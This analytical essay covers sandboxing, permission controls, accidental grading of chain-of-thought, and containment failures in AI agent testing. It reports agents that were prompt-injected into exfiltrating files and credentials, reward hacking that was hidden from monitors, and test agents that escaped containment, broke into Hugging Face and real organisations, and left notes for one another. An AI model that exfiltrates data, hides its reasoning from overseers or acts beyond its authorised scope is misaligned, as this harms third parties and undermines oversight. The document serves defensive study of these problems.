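Cowork's virtual machine could contact only domains on an allowlist, which had to include Anthropic's service because Cowork can't work without it. Someone outside Anthropic reported that a document with hidden instructions could get Claude to upload the user's files to another person's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

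Anthropic now describes each entry in the list of allowed domains as a grant of capability, because permission to contact a domain is permission to use every function the domain offers. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. An administrator who allows a code-hosting site so that the agent can download software has also given the agent a place to publish the company's files. The sandbox documentation warns about broad domains such as github.com for this reason.

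The fix for Cowork was a proxy inside the virtual machine that checks whose account a request uses. The proxy accepts only requests with the token issued to that virtual machine for the session. Anthropic placed the check there because, on its servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect, since the user had apparently made the request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network destinations would have stopped the transfer. Auto mode has since added a category of actions it should refuse even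 if the user requests them, including sending secrets outside, but the classifier still has to recognise them.

Anthropic concluded that the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux filter on the requests a program can make to the kernel) had been dependable across its products, while the allowlist proxy it built itself had failed. It attributes the difference to the years of attacks the mature tools have survived. This is plausible, but the incidents are a weak test of it, because an attacker who can send files out through an allowed domain has no reason to attack the hypervisor.

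Custom components are also hard to avoid entirely. The fix for the failed proxy was another custom proxy, and Anthropic's documentation suggests one to Claude Code users who need to inspect encrypted traffic. A standard sandbox can't determine which Anthropic account a request is supposed to use. It is more practical to keep custom components small and review them most closely. Anthropic says it concentrated its review on them before launching code execution on claude.ai.

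Outsiders can rarely check conclusions like these. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account because most sandbox products are too poorly documented for anyone to know how far to trust them.

### How enforcement becomes optional again

According to the May 2026 documentation, users had to turn on Claude Code's sandbox themselves. If it couldn't start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it. To prevent this, a company had to set `failIfUnavailable` to true. The sandbox could easily fail to start on Linux, where it needs two extra packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu block one of them, bubblewrap, until someone changes a security setting.

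A working sandbox also has exceptions, most of them there for good reasons:

- If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may try it again outside, with the user's approval. This brings back the prompt that the sandbox was supposed to replace. Administrators can disable the option.
- Some tools don't work in the sandbox at all. The documentation suggests excluding Docker, a widely used program for running software in containers, and an excluded command runs outside the sandbox every time.
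- Users can add writable folders to a company's list, because Claude Code combines the lists from different settings files.

Approval prompts have weakened in a similar way. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node script, which is almost the same as allowing everything, since a script can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. Auto mode partly fixes the problem by ignoring the broadest allow rules while it is on.

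Companies can remove some of these choices with a central policy file. GitHub added a setting that stops developers from skipping permission prompts in two clients of its coding assistant Copilot, the command-line tool and VS Code (GitHub, *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026). Copilot fetches the policy when a user signs in, refreshes it every hour and gives it priority over the user's own settings (GitHub, *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available*, 2026).

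Even so, the policy works only where a client loads it. In July, GitHub (2026) let companies deliver the policy through their device-management software, so that the command-line tool and VS Code apply it however a developer signs in. Later that month, GitHub (2026) extended it to the Copilot app and Copilot's cloud agent, which the central policy had not covered before, and warned administrators that any client outside the policy "is a gap".

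Policy files can also fail without an error message. If the file is in the wrong place, contains a misspelled setting or never reaches a developer's machine, the agent may run with looser rules. Every setting in GitHub's file is optional, so leaving out the one that stops users from skipping permission prompts is not an error. The administrator sees the rule in the repository and assumes that it applies, even though nothing enforces it on the developer's machine.

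A validator can catch a malformed file before it goes out, but it can't show that every client has loaded the file. A more direct test is to try to enable the forbidden mode on an ordinary developer's machine and confirm that the client blocks it. This test is worth repeating after each update, since a new version or a new client can change the result.

### Codex starts from the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex uses many of the same tools, including Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. It differs mainly in its default settings. The table compares the local versions, based on Anthropic's pages and on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as it stood in June 2026.

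| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Network access for commands | With the sandbox on, approved domains only | Off |
| Who reviews risky actions | A classifier, on individual and team plans since August 2026 | The user |
| What needs review | Most actions that could do harm, apart from edits in the project | Mainly actions that go beyond the sandbox or have effects in connected apps |

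Codex recommends a mode that lets it edit files and run commands freely within a folder if the folder is under version control. For other folders it recommends read-only access, which is sensible because there may be no earlier copy to restore. Even in a writable folder, Codex keeps the version history and its own project settings read-only, so a sandboxed command can't erase the history or loosen the agent's rules. This partly addresses NVIDIA's concern about protections that an agent can modify. In the cloud version, Codex removes secrets before the agent starts work.

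Codex users can also turn on an automatic reviewer called Auto-review. It reviews only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, and if it fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two reviewers, using 720 prompt-injection attempts against each combination of model and mode. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models, so most of the difference seems to come from the models rather than the reviewers. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. It therefore doesn't show which set of defaults is safer.

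Users can quickly remove Codex's default protections too. If a user turns on network access for commands, those commands can reach any destination unless the user also turns on a separate proxy, which is off by default. A single flag, with the alias `--yolo`, removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. Internally, OpenAI allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones.

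Anthropic advises containing the agent's environment first and steering the model's behaviour second. Codex's defaults follow that advice more closely than Claude Code's, which put the classifier first and leave the sandbox to the user. Anthropic's reason is that sandboxes take work to maintain and break tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer. But a developer can use both, and Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one".

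## Keeping a model's reasoning away from its grader

Auto mode's classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations, and AI developers try to keep a similar separation during training. Many models write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before an answer or action, and researchers read it for signs of cheating or hidden aims. The rule is never to show this text to the *grader*, the program or model that scores behaviour during reinforcement learning. Anthropic and OpenAI have both broken the rule by accident, Anthropic several times.

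### Why developers avoid scoring the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task x, writes its reasoning z and then produces an answer or a series of actions y. One such attempt is an *episode*. The grader returns a reward r, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward episodes more likely. In the simplest version, the adjustment is proportional to

r · [ ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z) ]

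where π is the probability that the model assigns to a text and ∇ is the direction of change in the model's weights that raises it. The reward multiplies both terms, so training always changes the reasoning as well as the answer. The rule concerns what r may depend on. If r depends only on x and y, a line of reasoning gains only by leading to better answers. If r also depends on z, the model can earn more by rewording its reasoning while doing exactly the same thing.

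Suppose a model is asked to repair a program, and it writes in its reasoning that the fix is hard, so it will make the test pass without fixing the program. This is *reward hacking*, earning a high score without doing the intended work. A grader that reads the plan lowers the score. The model can then avoid the penalty by giving up the trick or by leaving the plan out of its reasoning. If the trick itself is hard to spot, both earn the same reward.

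OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that GPT-4o, reading the chain of thought (CoT) of the stronger model o3-mini, caught reward hacking in coding tasks far better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. The researchers then made such a monitor part of the training reward. A little of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but with too much, the agents kept hacking and stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. A developer who breaks the rule and grades a model's reasoning may therefore see an improvement at first.

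Reasoning text is an incomplete record even without this pressure. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's interpretability tools indicated that in about 29% of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write so in its reasoning. Anthropic's risk report on that model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), expresses little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning text is complete. It relies on the weaker claim that a model can do only limited step-by-step thinking about something it doesn't write down. A complicated covert plan should therefore usually leave traces in the text, unless training has taught the model to remove them.

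### A rule that every environment has to follow

Until recently this rule was largely a convention. When Anthropic (2025) amended its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, it described "our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought".

Reinforcement learning uses many *environments*, each with its own tasks and code for computing the reward. That code has to select what the grader receives. An episode is usually stored as one transcript of the task, reasoning, tool calls and answer, and the simplest way to call a grader is to pass it the whole transcript. If an engineer forgets to remove the reasoning, the grader still returns a score and training continues without an error.

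Anthropic's only explanation for its largest exposure is a technical error that let reward code see the reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, suggests, while labeling this as speculation, that many teams probably built environments in parallel, that each could make the mistake independently, and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

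### The exposures at Anthropic and OpenAI

The rule was unsettled in the first known case, Claude Opus 4 in 2025, so the case wasn't quite a violation. Redwood Research concludes that Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid training on the reasoning. It cites Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), which the outside evaluator METR reviewed with access to the redacted passages. Redwood credits both organisations with clearing the matter up. A scanner would not have helped, because Anthropic had not clearly decided what counted as a fault.

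Anthropic was trying to follow the rule by the time it trained Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A technical error still exposed the model's reasoning to its grader in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic disclosed the error in the system card.

A separate and much larger error had affected the same model. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that reward code had received the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes. The affected environments covered computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so finding the smaller leak had not led anyone to discover it.

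The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates Anthropic's next risk report to 14 August 2026. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the August report's estimates of exposed episodes for six models, from 0.2% for Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also admitted that it had more than once believed almost all the leaks were closed and then found others. The Mythos Preview figure is lower than April's 8%, perhaps because it counts only exposed episodes that Anthropic trained on. But thezvi describes the August estimates as lower bounds.

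OpenAI disclosed its own case in 2026. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, some of the language models that graded recent OpenAI models during training could see their reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI found this by building a system to detect such grading and running it on past training runs. Redwood Research had earlier applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" at keeping the reasoning free of training pressure, partly because OpenAI's models describe their bad intentions so openly. Evidently, even well-informed outsiders can't tell from a model's behaviour whether its developer followed this rule.

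Anthropic reviewed its training, but for other problems. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour by the model. The model's behaviour can be unremarkable even when the grader receives too much of the transcript. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic also searched its environments for ways to cheat and for mismatches between the task and the reward. It found numerous problems, but missed that the model's reasoning was reaching graders.

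### What a sample of 100 would have caught

Redwood Research suggests a much smaller review, in which someone reads 100 randomly chosen grader inputs exactly as the grader received them. If a share q of the inputs contains reasoning, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one such input is 1 − (1 − q)^n, the same formula as in the first section. If 8% of the inputs contain reasoning, the chance that a sample of 100 misses the fault is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%.

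Setting the formula equal to 95% gives the sample size needed for a fairly reliable audit:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 / q

The table applies both calculations to the published shares.

| Model | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 random inputs reveal it | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April estimate | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview, August estimate | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
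| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 93.5% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | 213 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | 1,109 |
| Opus 4.6, August estimate | 0.2% | 18% | 1,497 |
| Opus 4.6, the early error alone | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | About 30,000 or more |

An afternoon of reading would almost certainly have caught the fault in Mythos Preview but would probably have missed the one in Opus 4.8. Finding no exposed reasoning in a sample of 100 shows only that the exposed share is likely below about 3%.

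The calculation assumes that the reader recognises reasoning as a fault. Redwood Research adds that somebody would have had to tell the reader clearly that it is one, and the Opus 4 episode suggests this might not have happened. It also points out that there may be no representative sample of environments to draw from before the first training run.

Random sampling is also inefficient for finding this kind of fault. The mistake is usually in an environment's code, so it should affect most or all of that environment's episodes. Checking one input from each environment would then reveal it, however rarely that environment comes up in training. Faults limited to one period are similarly easier to find by sampling from that period. If 0.01% of all episodes are exposed and all of them fall in the last 1% of training, the rate within that period is 1%, and checking 299 inputs from it gives a 95%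 chance of finding an exposed episode. Redwood Research recommends focusing some auditing on influential periods like the end of training.

It estimates that noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that a process that somewhat reliably caught faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are outsiders' guesses about another company's systems, but even if they are ten times too low, the effort is small compared with training a frontier model.

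### Scanning, changing the reasoning, and removing the field

OpenAI's remedy was automated scanning. A program can inspect every grader input, so it can find a fault that affects one episode in 10,000 as easily as one that affects one in ten, provided it recognises the fault. But it may not recognise reasoning that reaches the grader in an unfamiliar format or as another model's summary. To make the search easier, a developer could plant a unique string in the reasoning of some test episodes and look for it in the grader's input, though a summary might drop the string. A scan of past runs also comes too late for the models those runs produced, and scanning helps the next model only if the developer keeps doing it.

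Redwood Research proposes a test that doesn't depend on recognising anything:

1. Take a random finished episode.
2. Change the reasoning and leave everything else as it was. The new text might announce an intention to cheat.
3. Compute the reward for both versions.
4. Compare the difference with the variation that appears when the same version is scored twice.

If changing only the reasoning moves the reward by more than its usual variation, the reasoning influences the reward by some route. The tester doesn't need to know the route, so the test also catches reasoning that reaches the grader as a summary or in an odd format. The test works best on graders that are ordinary programs. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total should return the same reward every time for the same spreadsheet, so any change reveals a fault.

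A language model grader's scores vary from one run to the next, so small influences are hard to detect. Detecting a shift one tenth as large as this random variation takes around 1,600 scorings of each version, by a standard formula for comparing two averages. The rule forbids giving the grader the reasoning at all, but the test only measures whether the reasoning influences the scores. It can therefore miss a grader that receives the reasoning but reacts only to statements the tester didn't think to insert.

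The third remedy is to give the grader a record with no field for the model's reasoning. The central training software would remove the reasoning before any environment's code ran, and pass on only the task, the tool calls and the answer. An engineer who forgot the rule would still comply with it, and one whose code tried to read the reasoning would get an error, much as in the type-error row of the first section's table. Redwood Research mentions infrastructure changes only in general terms, and neither company appears to have published a design like this.

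Such an interface would still have gaps. Agents alternate between reasoning and tool calls, so the software has to find every stretch of reasoning in a long episode. A free-text field called "notes" would again let reasoning reach the grader. Some models also do part of their reasoning in the answer itself, which the grader needs.

Reasoning can also reach the training signal through the filters that select training examples. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on example transcripts from earlier models, and some of the filters that selected them could read the reasoning. Anthropic lists this as a deliberate exception to its rule. Restricting the grader's inputs would not cover these filters, so complete mediation would require a rule for them too.

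Unlike graders, monitors need to see the model's reasoning, because their purpose is to catch bad intentions. They can have access to it as long as their verdicts don't affect the reward. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a new classifier to monitor them. Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid rewarding the model for evading it, and kept some environments paused until people could review them.

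The three remedies complement each other. The interface prevents the common mistake, the reward-change test can run on each new environment before training uses it, and scanning can find whatever got through. According to Webull, Anthropic aims to reduce the leak to below 0.1% of episodes with its new controls, a more modest target than a complete ban. At that rate, a run of ten million episodes would still expose up to 10,000, and confirming the rate would take about 3,000 randomly sampled inputs, all of them clean.

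### Did the exposure do any harm?

The 8% would be largely harmless if the reasoning had little effect on scores in the affected environments. This is possible, since a computer-use task may be scored only on whether the right file ended up in the right folder. However, Anthropic reports that in some cases the reward code included preference models, which are trained to predict which response people would like better. A preference model could easily give a lower score to reasoning that contained a plan to cheat or an unpleasant remark.

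Anthropic's April report said it was plausible that the model's ability to hide its reasoning had been affected, but did not settle the question. It reported one suggestive change, on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In transcripts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier Claude models. On a second, unpublished test of the same kind, it did slightly better or slightly worse than its predecessor depending on the setting. When researchers replaced its reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, its performance didn't suffer, so it did not seem to be hiding information in the wording.

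The rise on SHADE-Arena is weak evidence about the cause, because Mythos Preview was much more capable in general than earlier models, and Opus 4.6 had some exposure too without showing the same success. By August, though, Anthropic had apparently taken a firmer view. thezvi reads the new risk report as saying that Anthropic accepts the leak substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning, but found no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the underlying model as among the most capable the company had tested at controlling its reasoning text and at completing covert side tasks, and called this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

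OpenAI's evidence is more reassuring. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measurable effect on the rewards. A separate score for how well monitors can read a model's intentions stayed roughly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

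Redwood Research judged that this removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is that these measurements could miss rare effects. Graders with access to the reasoning agreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If two such graders without access disagree 3% of the time, which Redwood Research thinks is plausible, an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning could go unnoticed.

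Redwood Research illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case. Suppose the model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those episodes. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while otherwise reasoning as before, without changing the monitorability score. With 1.5% of episodes affected, the grader would lower the reward in only 0.0015% of all episodes. Redwood Research gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error. It guesses that the whole run used roughly ten trillion tokens, so even the lower percentage would amount to about 150 million tokens.

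It is not known whether this is enough to teach a model such a habit. OpenAI deliberately applied pressure to the reasoning in experiments, all but one of which used more affected samples than any of the released models had. The properties it measured didn't change much. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but suspects that rare admissions of bad intent may respond at a different speed. It estimates that there is perhaps a 3% chance that the accident suppressed such admissions.

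Even in that case, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action that took planning. The developer would lose the early warning from stray remarks that reveal a bad aim before the model acts on it. Later models trained on the affected model's outputs could also learn to leave out such remarks. Redwood Research's estimate also depends on trusting most of what OpenAI reports. Redwood writes that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

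### Grading only the answer can change the reasoning too

A more basic objection is that reasoning may become less honest even if the grader never sees it. In *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, researchers trained a model on tasks where it could read the correct answer from a variable called GROUND_TRUTH. They penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the model's outputs but not in its reasoning. The phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning too, yet the model kept reading the variable and performed just as well. When a language model judged the outputs instead, the trained model also talked less about reading the verifier's code in both its outputs and its reasoning.

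The formula above suggests how this *spillover* can happen. The same weights write the reasoning and the answer, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. Reasoning that omits the forbidden phrase also makes the answer more likely to omit it, and training reinforces both. A commenter on *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* pointed out that the model in the experiments, Qwen3-4B, was small, and expected a weaker effect in models that distinguish more sharply between reasoning and answers. The commenter added that the model had only stopped mentioning something and had not learned to write its reasoning in code, which would be a more serious problem.

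Claude models may be especially prone to spillover. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview occasionally writes text resembling its private reasoning in its replies to users, which graders are allowed to read. The model's early training also used transcripts from older Claude models, in a lineage that goes back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and that this kind of indirect pressure explains more of the difference than the accidents do.

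Other parts of training can affect the reasoning without any grader. Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving too far from an earlier version of itself. *Preliminary investigation KL penalties in RL can increase* treats this penalty as a hidden reward on the reasoning that can conflict with the task reward. It also suggests that training a model to imitate another may have a similar effect.

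In its review of the OpenAI case, Redwood Research concludes that outside activists and company staff should not focus too heavily on accidental grading, because preventing it may not be enough to keep reasoning readable. That seems right, but accidental grading is still worth preventing, because direct grading is the one source of pressure that a developer can remove almost completely with a few weeks of engineering. Spillover is still a research problem. One approach under study, which its developers call Mind and Face, has one model write the reasoning and another the answer, so that a penalty on the answer doesn't train the model that writes the reasoning. Early results are somewhat positive.

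The rule "the grader never sees the reasoning" is precise enough for a program to check. But developers want the reasoning to stay informative, and a training run can follow the rule in every episode and still end up with uninformative reasoning.

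## Test environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can break into computers, which helps them decide what safeguards it needs. They usually turn off the filters that block hacking and give the model a simulated target. This is safe only if the model cannot affect anything outside the test. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute acknowledged tests in which models had acted on real systems unrelated to the exercise. Meta has reported a similar case, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

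### Two kinds of boundary

A tester can limit a model's reach through the network or through the prompt. A network boundary leaves the test machine with no route to outside systems, or with routes only to approved ones. A limit on which outside destinations a program can send data to is called an *egress control*. A scope boundary is an instruction in the prompt that lists the machines the model may attack. It is a convention, much like the code freeze at Replit, because it relies on the model to comply.

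Raftari (2026) points out in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that network rules and prompts cannot replace each other. A network rule cannot distinguish an authorised attack on a simulated server from the same attack on a real server that is also reachable. A prompt can specify that only the simulated server is an authorised target, but it cannot block an attack on the real one.

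Most testers both describe the environment in the prompt and restrict network access, and a mistake in one can undermine the other. If the prompt describes an offline simulation while the network is open, a model that believes the prompt may assume any website it reaches is part of the exercise. The false statement can then do more harm than saying nothing, as can a wrong read-only label on an MCP tool.

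The table compares the cases. For Anthropic and Google it relies on the company statements and press reports that Raftari collects.

| Test | What staff believed | What was true | How it came to light | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal | Agents had no internet access and could not contact agents on other tasks | They managed both through a shared server | One team saw signs in late May, and a security alert on 19 July exposed the rest | About eight weeks, with a three-day break |
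| OpenAI, at the testing company Irregular | The test was offline | Someone had left it connected | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Unknown |
| Anthropic, at an outside evaluator | The test was offline | It had live internet access | Anthropic searched its past test sessions | Over seven months from the earliest known incident to its disclosure |
| Google, at Irregular | The test was offline | It had live internet access | Irregular described a notification in late July | About two months or more |
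| UK AI Security Institute | Agents would use the internet only to support attacks on a simulated network | Some also acted on real outside services | Monitoring detected unusual data transfers | Three days |

### OpenAI's package server

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as "highly isolated". Agents could directly reach only an internal server that supplied software packages, but that server was connected to the internet so that it could fetch packages from public sites. Agents exploited flaws in the server to reach the internet through it. The boundary lacked complete mediation because OpenAI had blocked the direct path to the internet but left this indirect one.

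Staff also wrongly believed that agents working on separate tasks could not communicate. Many test runs shared one login to the package server, and agents began leaving notes there for each other. An agent's discoveries could therefore outlast its run, even though each run had a fresh sandbox.

The report that OpenAI published in August lists several occasions when staff saw part of the problem:

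- Agents had internet access by 26 May. Around that time an internal team saw both the notes and the forbidden connections.
- On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop.
- On 5 July, after the overloaded server had failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and closed the routes they knew about. The leaders in charge of the response did not grasp the significance of the notes.
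- Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

Between 10 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was affected, apparently without suspecting its own agents. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July.

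Responders kept fixing only the immediate fault. Raftari proposes restarting a test after an incident only once a supervised attack has confirmed that the new boundary holds. That would quite possibly have worked here, since the agents needed only about a day to get out again.

OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have triggered an earlier response. METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

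### Did the agents know they were out of bounds?

At least one agent recognized that it might be overstepping its limits. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent's reasoning describes using a leaked credential against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside the intended scope, then returns to the goal of finding the solution.

Instructions still make a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models compromised outside infrastructure during the same kind of test. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and agent framework of OpenAI's commercial products. That would be an excellent result for a single customer session, but a laboratory runs far more sessions. If one run in ten had crossed the boundary before, a hundredfold reduction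 would still leave about one run in 1,000 that did.

The pressure to cheat came largely from tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Agents given more reasoning effort were also more likely to join in.

### Anthropic and Google: an environment run by someone else

The prompt presented the exercise to Anthropic's models as an offline simulation, but the outside evaluator's environment had live internet access, as Siddik (2026) also notes in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*. The models therefore did not have to break out to reach real systems. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real organisation, and the model mistook that organisation's systems for part of the exercise. In another, a model published a malicious package in the public index of Python software, where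 people unconnected with the test could have installed it.

One internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but others did not. Anthropic treated their failure to stop as a fault in the models as well as in the network. It said the problems to fix were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow goal.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found in a review of 141,006 test sessions. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth, from January, in sessions that the review had left out. Reviewing sessions for incidents is slow. If each of the first three incidents took up one session, that is about one session in 47,000, too rare for a small random sample to find. Checking directly whether a test environment can reach the internet is much easier, because a script that tries to open a public web page from inside it takes a few seconds and can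 run before every test.

Google's case is similar but less well documented. During a test by Irregular in May, Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had believed their websites were in scope. Google reports that Gemini stopped in all three instances, though only after gaining access. The company reportedly did not announce the incidents at first because it judged that they had done the organisations no damage. The press reported them in September.

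The same problem occurred when Irregular tested OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI (2026), the testers told the models that they had no internet access, and the name of a fictional target matched a real domain. A model then broke into the real website. Irregular told OpenAI that related incidents in the same environment had involved other labs.

The evaluator built the test environment and controlled its network, while the AI company supplied the model. Anthropic supplied its model with the usual hacking safeguards deliberately turned off. Each side could reasonably expect the other to have made it safe to run the model in that environment, much as MCP host and server developers each leave confirmation to the other. Nobody seems to have been responsible for checking that the environment matched its description in the prompt before a test began.

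Raftari suggests that the AI company make one person responsible for the whole test and the evaluator make another responsible for the environment, while a security lead verifies the containment and has the authority to stop the test. The contract would also set deadlines for reporting incidents. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and then added checks before each engagement. OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees on scope, isolation and stop conditions with its partners, which suggests that these terms had been too loose.

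### The UK test with the internet switched on

The UK institute's test was different because its internet connection was deliberate. On 25 July the institute began an exercise in which agents had to break into three connected simulated environments. It gave them live internet access so that they could download their own tools and work more like human attackers. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

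According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another agent had left exposed, registered accounts with outside services, and put attack code meant for the simulated network on a server reachable from the internet. There is no evidence that the server affected anyone.

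The agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet, which the institute considers a possible contributing cause. A clearer prompt might well have prevented some of the 19 events. But the institute could not have listed every service on the internet, so the agents would still have had to judge which uses were acceptable. A failure rate cannot be calculated from the 19 events because the number of runs is not public.

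The institute did much better at detection. Its monitoring noticed the activity on 28 July, and staff contained it within roughly an hour.

### From filtered access to none

OpenAI first tried to make its existing arrangement safer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company required stronger sandboxes for code written by models and added network controls designed so that a single compromised service would not by itself open a path to the internet. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. It had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

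These changes did not prevent another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the network filtering of a restricted training environment. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models.

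OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, reports that the company has removed all live internet access from frontier training and taken three other measures. OpenAI's strongest models continually attack the containment to find weaknesses. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job is supposed to stop automatically. Staff can also order a halt that stops a job's model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI has also introduced *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe.

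### Do the new measures work?

Removing the connection is the easiest of these measures to assess, because a model cannot misuse a connection it does not have, whereas a filter has to handle every kind of request correctly. However, an offline environment still contains shared services and machines, and someone may later connect one of them to another network. OpenAI warns that gaps often arise from human error or from several unrelated changes over days or weeks. This erosion is the main reason to keep testing a boundary after it has passed once.

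How much repeated testing helps depends on how often the tests run and how good they are. Suppose a gap opens at a random moment, tests run at intervals of T, and each test has an independent chance d of finding the gap. The average wait for the next test is T/2. On average it takes 1/d tests to find the gap, so the tests that miss it add T(1/d − 1), and the gap stays open for an average of

T(1/d − 1/2)

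If each test has a 50% chance of finding the gap, daily tests take a day and a half on average to find it, and weekly tests take ten and a half days. In July the agents needed about one day, so even daily testing may be too slow without other barriers.

The first results show that the tests can find serious weaknesses. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the testers' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. It is much better that OpenAI's own testers found these, but the list doesn't show how many weaknesses remain. The testers are also at a disadvantage because they are existing models, and the training run they protect may produce a stronger one.

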